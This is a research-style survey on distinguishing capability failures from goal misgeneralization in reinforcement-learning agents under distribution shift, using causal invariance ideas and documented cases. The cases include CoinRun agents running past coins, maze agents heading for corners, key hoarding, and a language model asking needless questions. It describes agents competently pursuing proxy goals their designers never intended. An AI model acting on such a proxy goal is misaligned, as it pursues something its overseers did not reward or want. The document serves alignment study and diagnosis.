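# Telling Capability Failures from Goal Failures under Distribution Shift with Causal Invariance Methods

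## Two kinds of failure and the causal ideas needed to tell them apart

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by reward. The agent acts, a scoring rule returns a number, and training adjusts the agent so that it gets higher numbers. The result is a policy, the rule the agent uses to turn what it observes into actions. Policies that do well in training often do badly afterwards, in situations that differ from those they learned in. Researchers call that difference distribution shift. Bad behaviour after a shift can be a capability failure, in which the agent can no longer do what the task needs. It can also be a goal failure, which the literature calls goal misgeneralization, in which the agent still acts with skill but pursues something other than the intended goal, the one its designers rewarded and wanted.

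Causal invariance methods come from statistics and machine learning. They compare data from several settings to find relations that hold in all of them, on the reasoning that a relation that survives a change of conditions is more likely to be causal. Researchers usually use them to build better predictors. Using them to diagnose a failed agent first requires carefully defining the possible diagnoses.

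*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes one agent that fails in both ways. The agent moves through a simulated three-dimensional world full of obstacles and has to enter coloured spheres in an order it does not know at the start. It gets a reward for entering the correct next sphere and a penalty for entering a wrong one, and it can see the rewards it has received so far. During training it often shared the world with a scripted partner that visited the spheres in the right order and left at a random moment. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner left. It usually entered the spheres in the right order on its first try.

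Shah and colleagues then turned the agent's images upside down. It got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. In another test they left the images alone and swapped the partner for one that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent crossed the terrain as deftly as before, followed the bad guide from sphere to sphere, and collected penalty after penalty, scoring far worse than an agent that moves at random. What its designers would have liked is an agent that follows at first, registers the penalty, and starts exploring for itself. The reward had been correct throughout, and nobody ever paid the agent for following. (Training did include a side task of predicting where the partner stood, which may have helped to make the partner the thing to track.)

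### Why the verdict matters

The two failures need different repairs, and repairing one can make the other worse. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, explain this with an agent that plans using two learned models. A transition model predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and a reward model predicts the reward in each state. The agent uses them to estimate the total reward of many possible action sequences, then picks the best. If the agent fails in new conditions because its transition model is inaccurate there, a better transition model will probably help. If its reward model is biased, a better transition model lets it pursue the wrong goal more competently. Similarly, better vision might help the agent among the spheres cope with the upside-down images, but better navigation would only bring it to the wrong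 spheres sooner.

*2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) had already proposed measuring robustness on two axes, one for capabilities and one for alignment with the intended goal. People usually treat it as a single quantity, the amount of performance that survives a shift. Mikulik pointed out that more robustness is not always good, because for some systems total confusion in a new situation is preferable to competent pursuit of the wrong objective. The sphere agent is a small example, since standing still or wandering usually scores 0 or 1 and skilful following scores well below zero. Mikulik also conceded that nobody had an obvious way to measure the two axes. A drop in reward is easy to measure, but it is compatible with either failure.

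### Three definitions

Three groups have tried to make the distinction exact. Their definitions agree on the easy cases and part company on others.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ask for two things. The agent must earn low reward in the new conditions, and its behaviour must be goal-directed, which they make precise with a score that compares two explanations of its path: that it aims at some outcome, or that it merely executes a fixed rule. Their best-known case is CoinRun, a platform game in which every training level had its coin at the far right, next to a wall; when the coin lies elsewhere, the agent generally runs past it to the end of the level. "Get to the end" is here a proxy goal, one that calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but not after the shift. (*Goal misgeneralization* needs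 a shift that pulls the two apart, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) gives that a formal definition: training levels that seldom separate the goals, deployment levels that mostly do.)

Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be able to achieve the intended goal in the new conditions. They call an agent capable of a task if someone could tune it to do the task well quickly, compared with learning the task from scratch. The tuning could be a little further training or, for a language model, a better prompt. They describe this definition of capability as provisional. An agent's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well with no tuning. A goal failure occurs when the agent has the capabilities for the intended goal, but its behaviour is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with a different one. This definition does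 not require the agent to represent a goal explicitly.

The newest definition also sets the strictest requirement on skill. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) require the agent's policy to be optimal for the training objective in every training condition. In the new conditions, the policy must be optimal for some other utility function (a rule that assigns a value to each outcome) and do very badly by the original one. They do not address whether the agent could be brought to do the intended task.

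Applying each definition to a CoinRun agent that ends a level without the coin shows how the definitions differ. The table's columns are for Langosco, Shah and Friedl, in that order.

| What the agent does after the coin moves | Low reward, goal-directed | Could also do the intended task | Optimal for another utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs cleanly to the wall; brief tuning would make it fetch the coin | Goal failure | Goal failure | Goal failure |
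| Runs cleanly to the wall; the coin sits on a ledge that it has no skill to reach | Goal failure | Capability failure | Goal failure |
| Heads for the wall but falls into pits on half its runs | Goal failure, if aiming at the wall still explains its path best | Doubtful: it does the wall task poorly | Not a goal failure |
| Stops in the middle of the level | Capability failure | Capability failure | Capability failure, if "stand here" does not count as a goal |

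The ledge case matters most for repair because an agent with the wrong goal and a missing skill needs both fixed, and only the definition with the tuning test gives a reason to look for the missing skill. But watching the agent run to the wall is not enough to apply that test. The same problem arises with the sphere agent. Shah and colleagues list two skills that it visibly keeps, crossing the terrain and imitating another agent. Working out an order without a reliable guide is a further skill, and following a bad guide does not show whether the agent has it.

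The last row shows a problem common to all three definitions. Any behaviour is optimal under some utility function. For an agent that stands still, a function that rewards standing in that exact spot will do, and so will one that rewards everything equally. Without some limit on admissible goals, every capability failure can be relabelled as a goal failure. Langosco and colleagues limit them by giving each possible reward function a weight in advance. Shah and colleagues require a "non-trivial task" on which the agent scores near the optimum. Friedl and colleagues do not restrict the class of utilities in their definition. One could add a condition they use elsewhere, that the two utilities must favour the same policies in training. This would exclude "stand here", but it would still admit "visit the spheres when the image is upright, and stand still when it is not".

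People use the term *goal misgeneralization* more loosely than any of these definitions allow. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), for example, applies it to an agent whose policy is a readable decision tree. During training, the target was always in the top right corner of a grid and the lava was always in the same place. When either one moves, the agent gets stuck. The tree usefully shows that the agent had learned only that one layout, but Shah and colleagues use this same behaviour, getting stuck, to illustrate a capability failure.

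Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two kinds of failure separately. They trained agents to reach one particular object in a maze, then put them in mazes with two objects, often unfamiliar ones, and recorded which object each agent reached first. They counted separately the runs in which the agent reached neither object within 200 steps. Scores fitted to some of the object pairs predicted the more popular object in about 90 per cent of the held-out pairs. Training had not forced the agents to have consistent preferences between objects they had never seen together, so researchers can discover a coherent goal in an agent after a shift rather than merely assume one.

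### The third suspect: a mistaken belief

Suppose that the CoinRun agent does pursue the coin but expects to find it at the wall. It then runs to the wall with the right goal and all its skill. "Belief" and "goal" are shorthand here for whatever in the agent lets an observer predict what it will do, and neither word implies an inner life. Langosco and colleagues come close to this reading when they introduce the example. They remark that an agent trained with the coin in a fixed position might not recognise it elsewhere, which is a perceptual error, although they classify it as a case of wrong goals.

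Research on people also has to separate what someone wants from what they believe, because the same behavior can support different preferences depending on a belief that the observer cannot see. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that infers what someone likes from their route through a small grid of restaurants. In one case the Noodle Shop is closed, and the walker may or may not know it. If the walker firmly believes that the shop is open, a strong liking for noodles best explains the route. If the walker knows that it is closed, the same route carries no information about whether they like noodles.

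*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives an example of how much damage a false belief can do to an agent with the right goal. An imaginary medical system chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how often each succeeds in ordinary patients. Treatment 0 succeeds 40% of the time and treatment 1 succeeds 60% of the time. The system then meets patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a set value. The paper describes two causal models that give the same frequencies for ordinary patients but different predictions for these new ones. Working through their equations gives the following success rates for patients taking the second drug.

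| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 20 per cent | 80 per cent |
| Second model | 80 per cent | 40 per cent |

If the first model is true of the patients but the system uses the second, it will choose treatment 0, expect four successes in five, and get only one. The system has the intended goal and plans without error. More data of the old kind would not have corrected its model, because both models fit that data perfectly.

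A mistaken agent should change course when the evidence arrives, and an agent with another goal should not, but this test is reliable only if training gave the agent reason to learn to correct such mistakes. The trained agents in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) saw only a small patch of their grid and could act on outdated beliefs when objects swapped places. They learned to correct themselves as the episode went on because such swaps occurred in training. A CoinRun agent that never met a misplaced coin had no reason to learn to look for one, so its failure to turn back proves little. The same may be true of the sphere agent, which kept following its partner while the penalties mounted. Shah and colleagues observe that it could in principle have realised its mistake, but in all its training the partner had never been wrong. The agent would take the same path whether it wanted to please its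 guide or wanted the right order and trusted its guide absolutely.

None of the three definitions has a separate category for this case. An agent that runs to the wall looking for the coin earns little reward, behaves in a goal-directed way, and acts optimally for reaching the wall. Friedl and colleagues could describe the case, because they distinguish the true model of the environment from the agent's subjective one, but their definition of a goal failure does not use this distinction.

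False beliefs are hard to separate from the other two failures because they can affect both what an agent is able to do and what it ends up pursuing. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with agents that plan by proposing targets to themselves and judging which ones they can reach. Those judgements can be delusional. Correcting them reduces both kinds of failure, because judging whether a target is within reach is a skill that has to carry over to new conditions, and an agent that judges well is less likely to favour a bad target.

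A diagnosis can therefore come out in five ways:

- Lost skill. The agent can no longer do what the task needs. In their conference talk Langosco and colleagues illustrated this in CoinRun by corrupting the contrast of the images and leaving the coin where it was.
- Wrong goal. The skills carry over and serve a proxy goal.
- False belief. The goal is the intended one and the agent acts sensibly on a mistaken picture of the situation.
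- A mixture, such as the agent that makes for the wall and could not have climbed to the coin anyway.
- Undecided, where the evidence fits more than one of these equally well. This is a proper result. A forced choice would send someone off to make the wrong repair.

### Causes, interventions and invariance

The causal vocabulary is easiest to learn on a drawing with four dots: the position of the wall, the position of the coin, the agent's action, and the reward. Arrows run from direct causes to effects. An arrow goes from wall to coin, because the program that builds the training levels puts the coin beside the wall. Arrows go from wall and coin to action, since the agent sees both on the screen. Two more go from coin and action to reward. No arrow leads from the wall straight to the reward, as touching the wall pays nothing. Such a drawing is a causal graph. (Friedl and colleagues use a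 version with special symbols for the agent's decisions and utilities.)

Behind each dot stands a mechanism, the process that produces the variable from its direct causes:

```
wall    :=  the end of the level, wherever the level builder puts it
coin    :=  the place beside the wall
action  :=  policy(wall, coin)
reward  :=  10 if the run ends at the coin, otherwise 0
```

An intervention changes one mechanism and leaves the others alone. Moving the coin to a random place replaces the second line, so the coin's position no longer depends on the wall and the arrow between them disappears. This is a hard intervention, which *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) defines as one that removes every arrow pointing into the chosen variable. A level builder could also intervene more mildly, by putting the coin beside the wall nine times in ten. Training levels and altered levels are then two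 environments, meaning settings that have different data but share some mechanisms, here those for the wall, the action and the reward. Bellot and colleagues and Friedl and colleagues both treat distribution shift as a change to some mechanisms while the rest stay the same.

A relation is invariant if it stays the same across environments. Suppose a level has ten places, the last of them beside the wall, and a run earns 10 only if it ends at the coin. In training the coin is always beside the wall, and afterwards it is equally likely to be in any of the ten places. A run that ends at the coin earns 10 in both environments, but a run that ends at the wall earns 10 every time in training and one time in ten afterwards. The relation between reward and reaching the coin is therefore invariant, while the relation between reward and reaching the wall is not. The wall is a spurious feature because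 it predicted the reward in training without causing it. Nobody could have seen this difference from training data alone, because the wall and the coin always went together there.

The same drawing helps locate the failures. Moving the coin changes the world but not how the agent perceives it. Turning the images upside down or degrading their contrast changes the path from the positions to the action, which runs through the screen. In both cases the policy, as a function from images to actions, is the same as it was at the end of training. The agent fails because this fixed policy no longer fits the changed situation, so one cannot find the fault by looking for a mechanism that changed inside the agent.

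Interventions can still show what the policy responds to. If the runs end in the same place when only the coin moves, but follow the wall when only the wall moves, then the action depends on the wall and not on the coin. This establishes the arrows into the action, but not yet whether the failure is one of capability or of goals. The same pattern would appear if the agent were pursuing the wall, or if it were pursuing the coin and using the wall as a sign of where the coin is. It would also appear if the agent could no longer pick out a coin against an unfamiliar background and fell back on the landmark it could still see.

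Langosco and colleagues give some reason to expect more from invariance than this. They suggest that capability corresponds roughly to understanding how the environment works, and the goal to understanding what earns reward. How the environment works and what earns reward are separate mechanisms in the drawing, and a shift can change one without changing the other. They also suggest that training a model to find invariant predictors across varied environments might help it learn the true cause of its reward. That is a proposal for preventing goal failures, not for diagnosing them. The drawing has dots for the coin and the wall but none for skill, belief or goal, which are all hidden in the single line that produces the action. It is therefore unclear whether knowing what stays invariant among the visible variables would reveal which of the hidden ones failed.

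## Experiments in which the skill survives and the goal does not

Testing whether a method can tell skill, belief and goal apart requires agents whose cause of failure is already known from other evidence. Few such cases are well documented, and most of them involve small video games.

Langosco and colleagues built their experiments on Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games in which a program generates each level, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising moves. They normally trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The agent saw only pixels, and its network had no memory, so it chose each action from the current screen alone. This matters for the diagnosis because an agent that acts as if the coin is on the right cannot use what it saw on earlier screens to correct itself.

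### CoinRun and the invisible coin

When Langosco's team moved the coin to random reachable places, the CoinRun agent usually ran past it while dodging enemies and obstacles. It still picked up some coins, as any agent crossing a level from left to right would by accident. To estimate how many pickups were accidental, the team calculated how often the agent would hit a coin it could not see. An agent that ignored coins completely would collect visible coins no more often than invisible ones. Even when training had never included a displaced coin, the agent missed the coin less often than this baseline predicts, so the coin seems to have still had some influence on its behavior.

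Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network that does have a memory. They trained ten agents that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in training, and ran each one a thousand times. These agents earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests no pull at all. Even in the standard example, then, it is unsettled whether the proxy goal replaced the intended goal or merely outweighed it. (Shah and colleagues describe the CoinRun videos on their project page as cherry-picked, so the averages are the better evidence.)

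The evidence that the skill survived is good but partly indirect. Langosco's team counted a run as a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level. They counted these failures on levels like those used in training, and counted goal failures on the altered levels. The agent shows that it can still play the altered levels by reaching their ends. This is fairly convincing evidence in CoinRun, since only the coin has moved.

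### The wall that gives way

An agent that runs to the end of a level could be pursuing at least two proxy goals, "move right" and "go to the wall". Langosco and colleagues separated these goals and found that the agent was internally split between them.

Their training method gives the network two outputs, a policy and a value estimator. The value estimator, often called the critic, forecasts how much reward the agent will still earn from the current screen. Training uses this forecast to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected.

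The team gave the estimator 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin and some without. Its reward forecast was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference, so the estimator had learned to associate reward with the end of the level.

They then made the end wall permeable. A policy that shared the estimator's preferences would stop at the wall, or come back after passing through it. On all 114 occasions on which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. In a typical run the forecast peaked just before the wall, where the coin used to be, while the policy took the agent straight past that point. (These are 114 occasions and not 114 separately trained agents, so the figure is no guide to how often a fresh training run would give the same result.)

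"Move right" therefore describes this policy better than "reach the wall". The policy and the value estimator share most of their layers, yet they learned different proxies, neither of which was the coin. Langosco's team call the policy's goal "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". Inferring the agent's goal from its value estimator would give the wrong answer here, even though the estimator seems the natural place to look. The team also point out that a mismatch like this might cause a goal failure even in an agent whose estimator was correct.

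The permeable wall experiment does not rule out a false belief. The estimator predicts reward, so a high value at a wall with no coin appears to be a mistaken expectation rather than an unusual preference. A policy that acted as if the coin were further right would also go through the wall and keep going, because it has no memory of the place it has just passed.

### Corners, gems and lines

Langosco's team ran two more experiments in a maze, where the agent appears as a mouse. In one, the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When they placed it at random, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

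They also trained several sets of agents with the cheese placed at random inside a region at that corner, using a larger region for each set. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. This surprised the team, because by then the cheese was often not in the corner itself. Agents can evidently learn a proxy goal instead of the intended one even when the two don't match perfectly in training.

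*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines one of these agents, trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right five-by-five squares. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent often but not always heads for the top right corner, and the paper concludes that the network pursues several goals. A diagnostic method that assigns each agent exactly one goal would misdescribe this agent.

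In the other maze experiment, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so no location was favoured. Langosco's team then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 runs, leaving out those in which it had to cross the red line to get there. It also occasionally got stuck in a corner. The training reward fits both a goal of reaching lines and a goal of reaching yellow things, so preferring the gem is a goal failure only if the designers wanted the agent to reach lines.

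Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to reproduce the result and noticed that the agent could not always see the line or the gem. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 by 64 before the agent sees it. The shrinking erased the line in about half the mazes and the gem in about a fifth.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If the two objects vanish independently, the agent sees both in 40 per cent of mazes, only the gem in another 40, only the line in 10, and neither in 10. An agent with no preference, which goes to the visible object when it sees only one and otherwise splits its visits evenly, would reach the gem first in 65 per cent of runs. An agent that always chose the gem when it saw both would reach it first in 85 per cent. The observed 89 per cent is close to the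 second figure, so the preference is probably real, but much of the gap between 89 per cent and an even split may come from what the agent could see.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a cleaner version with five-by-five mazes, no dead ends and pure colours. A training run took 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours, and they trained more than 1,000 agents. They measured skill by the number of steps an agent took to reach either object (about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for a random one) and preference by which object it reached first. An agent steps on an object it cannot see about 20 per cent of the time on its way to another, so they counted reaching one object first 80 per cent of the time as a full preference.

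Most of the first hundred agents kept their skill and strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original. When the line was green, many preferred the line, and when it was blue, some agents lost their skill. These results seem to come from how a screen encodes colour. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel, and training gives it no reason to favour one. An agent that relies on green will then pick a green line over a yellow gem, which looks like a preference for shape. This explanation is incomplete, because in the version with plain black backgrounds, an agent's choice between red and green lines accounted for only about half of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line (R² = 0.56).

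Random seeds alone could produce both goal failures and capability failures. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, varying only the seed, and tested them on pairs of other objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another did worse than a random agent when the lines were pure red, green or blue. A diagnosis therefore applies to an individual trained network, not to the training procedure.

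### Collecting too much

In the keys and chests environment, the agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Langosco and colleagues trained it in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was good play. They then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent had come to treat keys as something like a goal in themselves, and it went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although it could use only half.

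The agent's behavior here shows both a wrong goal and a perceptual error. The game displays the keys the agent is carrying in the top right corner of the screen. Occasionally the agent tried to collect these pictures of keys and spent the rest of the run on it, leaving chests unopened. Wanting too many keys explains why the agent pursued the pictures, but failing to tell a key from a picture of one is a separate fault, which correcting the goal would not necessarily fix.

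Shah and colleagues built a similar case without changing the environment. Their agent plays on a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. It gains a point for each apple and loses one for colliding with a monster, unless it has a shield, in which case the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. To play well, the agent should collect shields while monsters remain and apples once the monsters are gone.

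One group of agents trained on runs of 25 steps, during which monsters were nearly always present. Shah's team tested them on runs of 200 steps. In these longer runs, the agents often destroyed every monster but kept picking up shields afterwards, and they ate fewer apples than agents trained on 200 steps. They still ate some apples, so their behaviour fell between "shields always" and "shields when there are monsters". Agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200.

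This is one of the more useful cases because those well-trained agents show how an agent that competently pursues the intended goal behaves in the same conditions. The comparison still cannot rule out a false belief, since an agent that wanted only apples and safety but expected more monsters would also stock up on shields.

The tree gridworld is harder to classify. The agent earns a point for each tree it chops on a 10-by-10 grid that holds at most ten trees, and it learns continuously without the world ever being reset. At each step a new tree may grow, with this probability:

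```
regrowth = max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + trees standing) / log(11))
```

The formula gives a tree about a 29 per cent chance of regrowing when nine trees are standing, about 9 per cent when one is, and one in a million when none are, so the best policy is to chop slowly when trees are scarce. In the experiment by Shah's team, the agent got better at chopping, cut down every tree in most copies of the world, and then went through a long period of almost no reward. It eventually learned to leave the trees alone when six or fewer remained and chop freely when there were seven or more.

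Shah's team interpret the crash as a goal failure. While the agent was clumsy, "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible" both meant chopping more, and it learned the second. But an agent pursuing high long-run reward that had never seen an empty grid would make the same mistake, because it would not have learned how much the last tree matters. In Ngo and colleagues' terms, the fault could be in the transition model instead of the reward model. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the diagnosis also depends on whether brief tuning would bring out the right behaviour. This agent recovered slowly, but partly because the empty grid gave it almost nothing to learn from, so the slow recovery does not show whether its goal or its capability failed.

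### A model that asks "What's 6?"

The remaining experiment from Shah and colleagues involves no reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten worked examples of a task in which a computer evaluates expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3. In each example, the computer asked for the values of two unknowns and then gave the answer. The written instructions told the computer to give the value of the expression once it knew all the variables.

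On new sums with one or three unknowns, the model usually asked the right number of questions. But given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked what 6 was, received the reply 6, and answered 8. Shah's team measured the model's probability of asking or answering on a hundred randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns, so the pattern does not rest on a few odd conversations. They describe the wrong goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. The tests with one and three unknowns rule out the simpler rule "always ask two questions".

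A reader commenting on *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?*, a post that accompanied the paper, found the word "goal" awkward for a language model and attributed the failure to faulty pattern-matching. The behaviour fits both descriptions. It is also unclear whether the model's arithmetic was sound throughout. In one sample conversation, it learned that *u* was −4 and gave the value of 6 + *u* as −4 instead of 2. The case as a whole shows that the model could do the sum after asking its pointless question, but it is weaker evidence of intact skill than a mouse that runs smoothly to a corner.

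### Preferences that nobody trained

All of these experiments test for one proxy goal suspected in advance. Brown and Young instead recorded which objects their agents prefer, without assuming a particular proxy. Their agents see an eight-by-eight maze, earn 1 for reaching the goal object, and lose 0.1 for each step that doesn't reach it. Each object has one of three colours and one of four shapes, so there are twelve possible goals.

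They trained one agent on each of the twelve goals, then trained copies of each agent further on each of the eight red or black goals, which gave 96 more. Their first analysis uses these 108 agents. A later one adds 190 agents trained with a distracting object in the maze, for a total of 298. The tests added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 pairs, and each agent ran 100 mazes with each pair.

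To see whether an agent's choices hang together, Brown and Young borrowed the rating system used in chess. Each object gets a score *V*, and the formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

```
P(reaches A before B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B) / 400))
```

A lead of 200 points corresponds to a probability of about 76 per cent. Brown and Young divided each agent's 276 pairs into four parts, fitted the scores on three of them and predicted the fourth. The success rate, averaged over all the agents and excluding near-ties, was 89.73 per cent, the figure given earlier as about 90 per cent. An agent with circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, could not have produced such a result across most of its pairs.

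Shape generally attracted the agents more than colour did. A cross was the strongest feature, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, was the weakest. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red things, whereas one trained on another red shape preferred red things and only weakly preferred the shape. In the gem experiment, colour mattered more than shape. The two results need not conflict, because Brown and Young drew each square of the maze at 16 by 16 pixels, while in the largest mazes of the original gem experiment an object could shrink to a pixel or two, too small to show much shape. Which proxy an agent learns depends partly on such details, and they are easy to overlook when its goals are the suspected problem.

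Earlier training also affected the agents' later preferences. One agent that learned to reach a blue object and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and the old shape. When two successive goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, and it learned to value the second goal's new feature much less than it otherwise would have. Brown and Young predicted much of this from the training history alone, using a small simulation with 57 fitted numbers shared by all the agents. Its average error, which measures how far the predicted probabilities were from the observed ones, was 0.15, compared with 0.20 for a version given only the last training stage and 0.37 for random guessing. Someone who examines only the final stage of training could therefore miss where a wrong goal came from.

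The study has two weaknesses as a source of known answers. First, when an agent reaches neither object, it may have been unable to find its way, or it may have had no goal of reaching either. Brown and Young treat this outcome as one more option that the agent can prefer, which is sensible for predicting behaviour but counts inability and indifference together. Second, they trained each agent only once. They argue that the many similar training histories partly make up for this, which seems fair for the broad patterns. But the 512 maze-runners that differed only in their seeds are a reason for caution when judging any single agent.

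### The cases as a benchmark

The collection is more useful if the failures are treated as matters of degree. Several of the experiments can gradually weaken the wrong goal by adding distinguishing levels to training, in which the proxy goal and the intended goal call for different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* does this most thoroughly. It describes three small grid worlds modelled on the earlier games: cheese in a corner, cheese on a dish, and keys and chests. It mainly compares training methods, but it also measures how many distinguishing levels ordinary training needs.

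The table lists those results alongside the earlier ones. The first CoinRun row comes from Langosco's team, and the second CoinRun row and the monster results come from Shah's.

| World | Change to training that removed most or all of the failure |
|---|---|
| CoinRun | A randomly placed coin in 2 per cent of levels |
| CoinRun, repeated | A coin anywhere in the last fifth of every level |
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese elsewhere in about 10 per cent of levels |
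| Cheese on a dish | Cheese away from the dish in about 1 per cent of levels |
| Keys and chests | More keys than chests in about 10 per cent of levels |
| Monsters | Runs of 100 steps instead of 25 |

The needed share of distinguishing levels varies tenfold between similar-looking worlds, so no single figure will carry over to a new task. But the variation can be used to test a diagnostic method. Its verdicts should shift from the proxy goal to the intended one across agents trained with no distinguishing levels, a few, and many.

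The 2025 grid worlds have other advantages. The agent receives an exact map of the grid instead of shrunken pixels, which removes the perception problem in the gem experiment. The researchers also scored each agent on both the intended goal and the proxy goal. If an agent scores low on reaching the cheese but high on reaching the corner in the altered levels, that is direct evidence that it can still navigate them. The researchers also kept the walls and starting point fixed while moving the cheese through 122 positions. Agents trained with more levels that distinguish the two goals succeeded over a larger part of the maze, so a single agent may pursue the cheese in some places and not in others.

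*AnyGoal* (2026) tests world models, which are networks that predict what will happen after an action, on behaviour aimed at goals absent from their training data. The models predict poorly even when that data included the relevant states and actions separately, which is a capability failure. The benchmark does not measure what goal an agent has learned, though its name might suggest otherwise.

The worlds in these experiments are tiny, and in nearly all of them the experimenters chose the proxy goal in advance and arranged the training so that it would work. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that many of their examples were deliberately constructed and so give little information about how often such failures arise in practice. The agent that followed a misleading partner is an exception, since other researchers had built it for a different purpose. The test may also be too easy if a method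 is given only two candidate goals, the coin and the right-hand side. Langosco and colleagues note that other goals might explain the behaviour they saw.

The labels given to these failures are also less certain than they look. Researchers mostly inferred the agent's unintended goal from its behaviour, which is the same evidence a new diagnostic method would use. If the method agrees with their label, that may only mean both made the same assumption, particularly where a false belief would explain the agent's behaviour equally well.

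The largest gap concerns agents that have lost some skill and also have the wrong goal. The examples arose by accident: the mouse that chases pictures of keys, a few of the colour-confused maze agents, and perhaps the language model with unreliable arithmetic. None of these studies damages skill and goal independently and by known amounts. Researchers could already do this in CoinRun by training agents with displaced coins in different shares of the levels, then testing each agent at several image contrast settings. Langosco's team used this contrast corruption to produce a pure capability failure.

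## Designing tests that separate a lost skill from a wrong goal

Unlike someone who trains an agent and can damage its skill and its goal by known amounts, a tester who inherits an agent that has already failed can only change the situations it meets and perhaps train a copy of it a little further. That is enough for a decent test if the steps come in a sensible order. The tester first lists the goals the agent might be pursuing and builds levels in which those goals call for different behaviour. The tester then changes the goal cues and the difficulty separately, checks the skills on their own, and finally trains a copy further to see how close the agent was to doing the intended task.

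### Listing the rival goals

A proxy goal has to earn nearly full reward in training, so we can look for one in whatever training kept fixed. The known cases suggest checking for a place (the corner), a direction (right), an appearance (anything yellow), a means to the reward (keys or shields), or a companion who always knew the way.

Writing each candidate goal as a reward function makes it possible to score the agent on that goal and work out the best behaviour for any given level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* defines the corner goal as a reward of 1 the first time the mouse steps into the corner. In the keys and chests world, a plausible proxy gives 1 − η for each key and η for each chest, where η can be anywhere between 0 and 1, so there is a whole family of possible goals. The paper instead counts the keys the mouse carried. The altered levels had at most three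 chests within reach, so a mouse carrying more than three keys was probably collecting more than it needed.

Two candidate explanations are easy to forget. The first is that the agent has a habit, such as "go up and right", which is a shortcut in the policy rather than a goal. A wall across the direct route will usually reveal this, because an agent heading for the corner goes around the wall, while an agent with the habit keeps pushing against it. The second is that the agent has the intended goal but a false belief about where the reward is.

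Candidate features can also come from the agent's own choices. Brown and Young fitted a preference score to each object, then averaged the scores of all the objects that shared a feature to get a value for that feature, such as "red" or "cross". Anyone with a simulator that takes little compute to run can do the same and add the highest-scoring features to the list. The method only covers features that someone thought to build into the test objects, so the list is never complete.

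### Levels in which the rivals part company

The formal definition of a distinguishing level compares policies that are best for the proxy with policies that are best for the intended goal. Write R for the intended goal, P for the proxy, and V_R(π, θ) for the total reward that policy π can expect in level θ under goal R, with later rewards counting slightly less. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* then sorts levels like this:

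```
non-distinguishing:  every policy that maximises V_P(π, θ)
                     also maximises V_R(π, θ)

C-distinguishing:    some policy that maximises V_P(π, θ)
                     has V_R(π, θ) < best V_R(θ) − C
```

If the cheese is in the corner, the shortest path to the corner is the shortest path to the cheese. An agent after either one takes the same steps and earns the same reward. Both hypotheses predict the result equally well, so a thousand such levels leave the odds between them where they were. (The levels are still good for checking skill, because an agent that fails on them has lost something.)

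These definitions serve to analyse training, but a diagnosis needs stricter ones. If walls seal off the corner, no policy can reach it, so all do equally well under the proxy goal, including one that ignores the cheese. The level therefore counts as distinguishing, yet an agent whose goal is the corner might do anything in it, even fetch the cheese. If walls instead seal off the cheese and leave the corner open, every policy earns nothing under the intended goal, so the level counts as non-distinguishing. The reward is uninformative, but the mouse's path can still be useful evidence, because walking straight to the corner is what the proxy goal predicts.

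In a test level, both goals should be reachable, and every policy that does well on one should do badly on the other. In CoinRun, the coin should therefore be on a side branch rather than on the direct route to the wall, where an agent running to the wall would pick it up by accident. Each generated level is also worth checking individually. The researchers counted a corner level as distinguishing whenever the cheese was not in the corner, but they note that this is only approximately right because random walls sometimes cut the cheese off. The approximation hardly matters in training, but in a test, an agent that fails because it can't reach the cheese can look as if it has the wrong goal.

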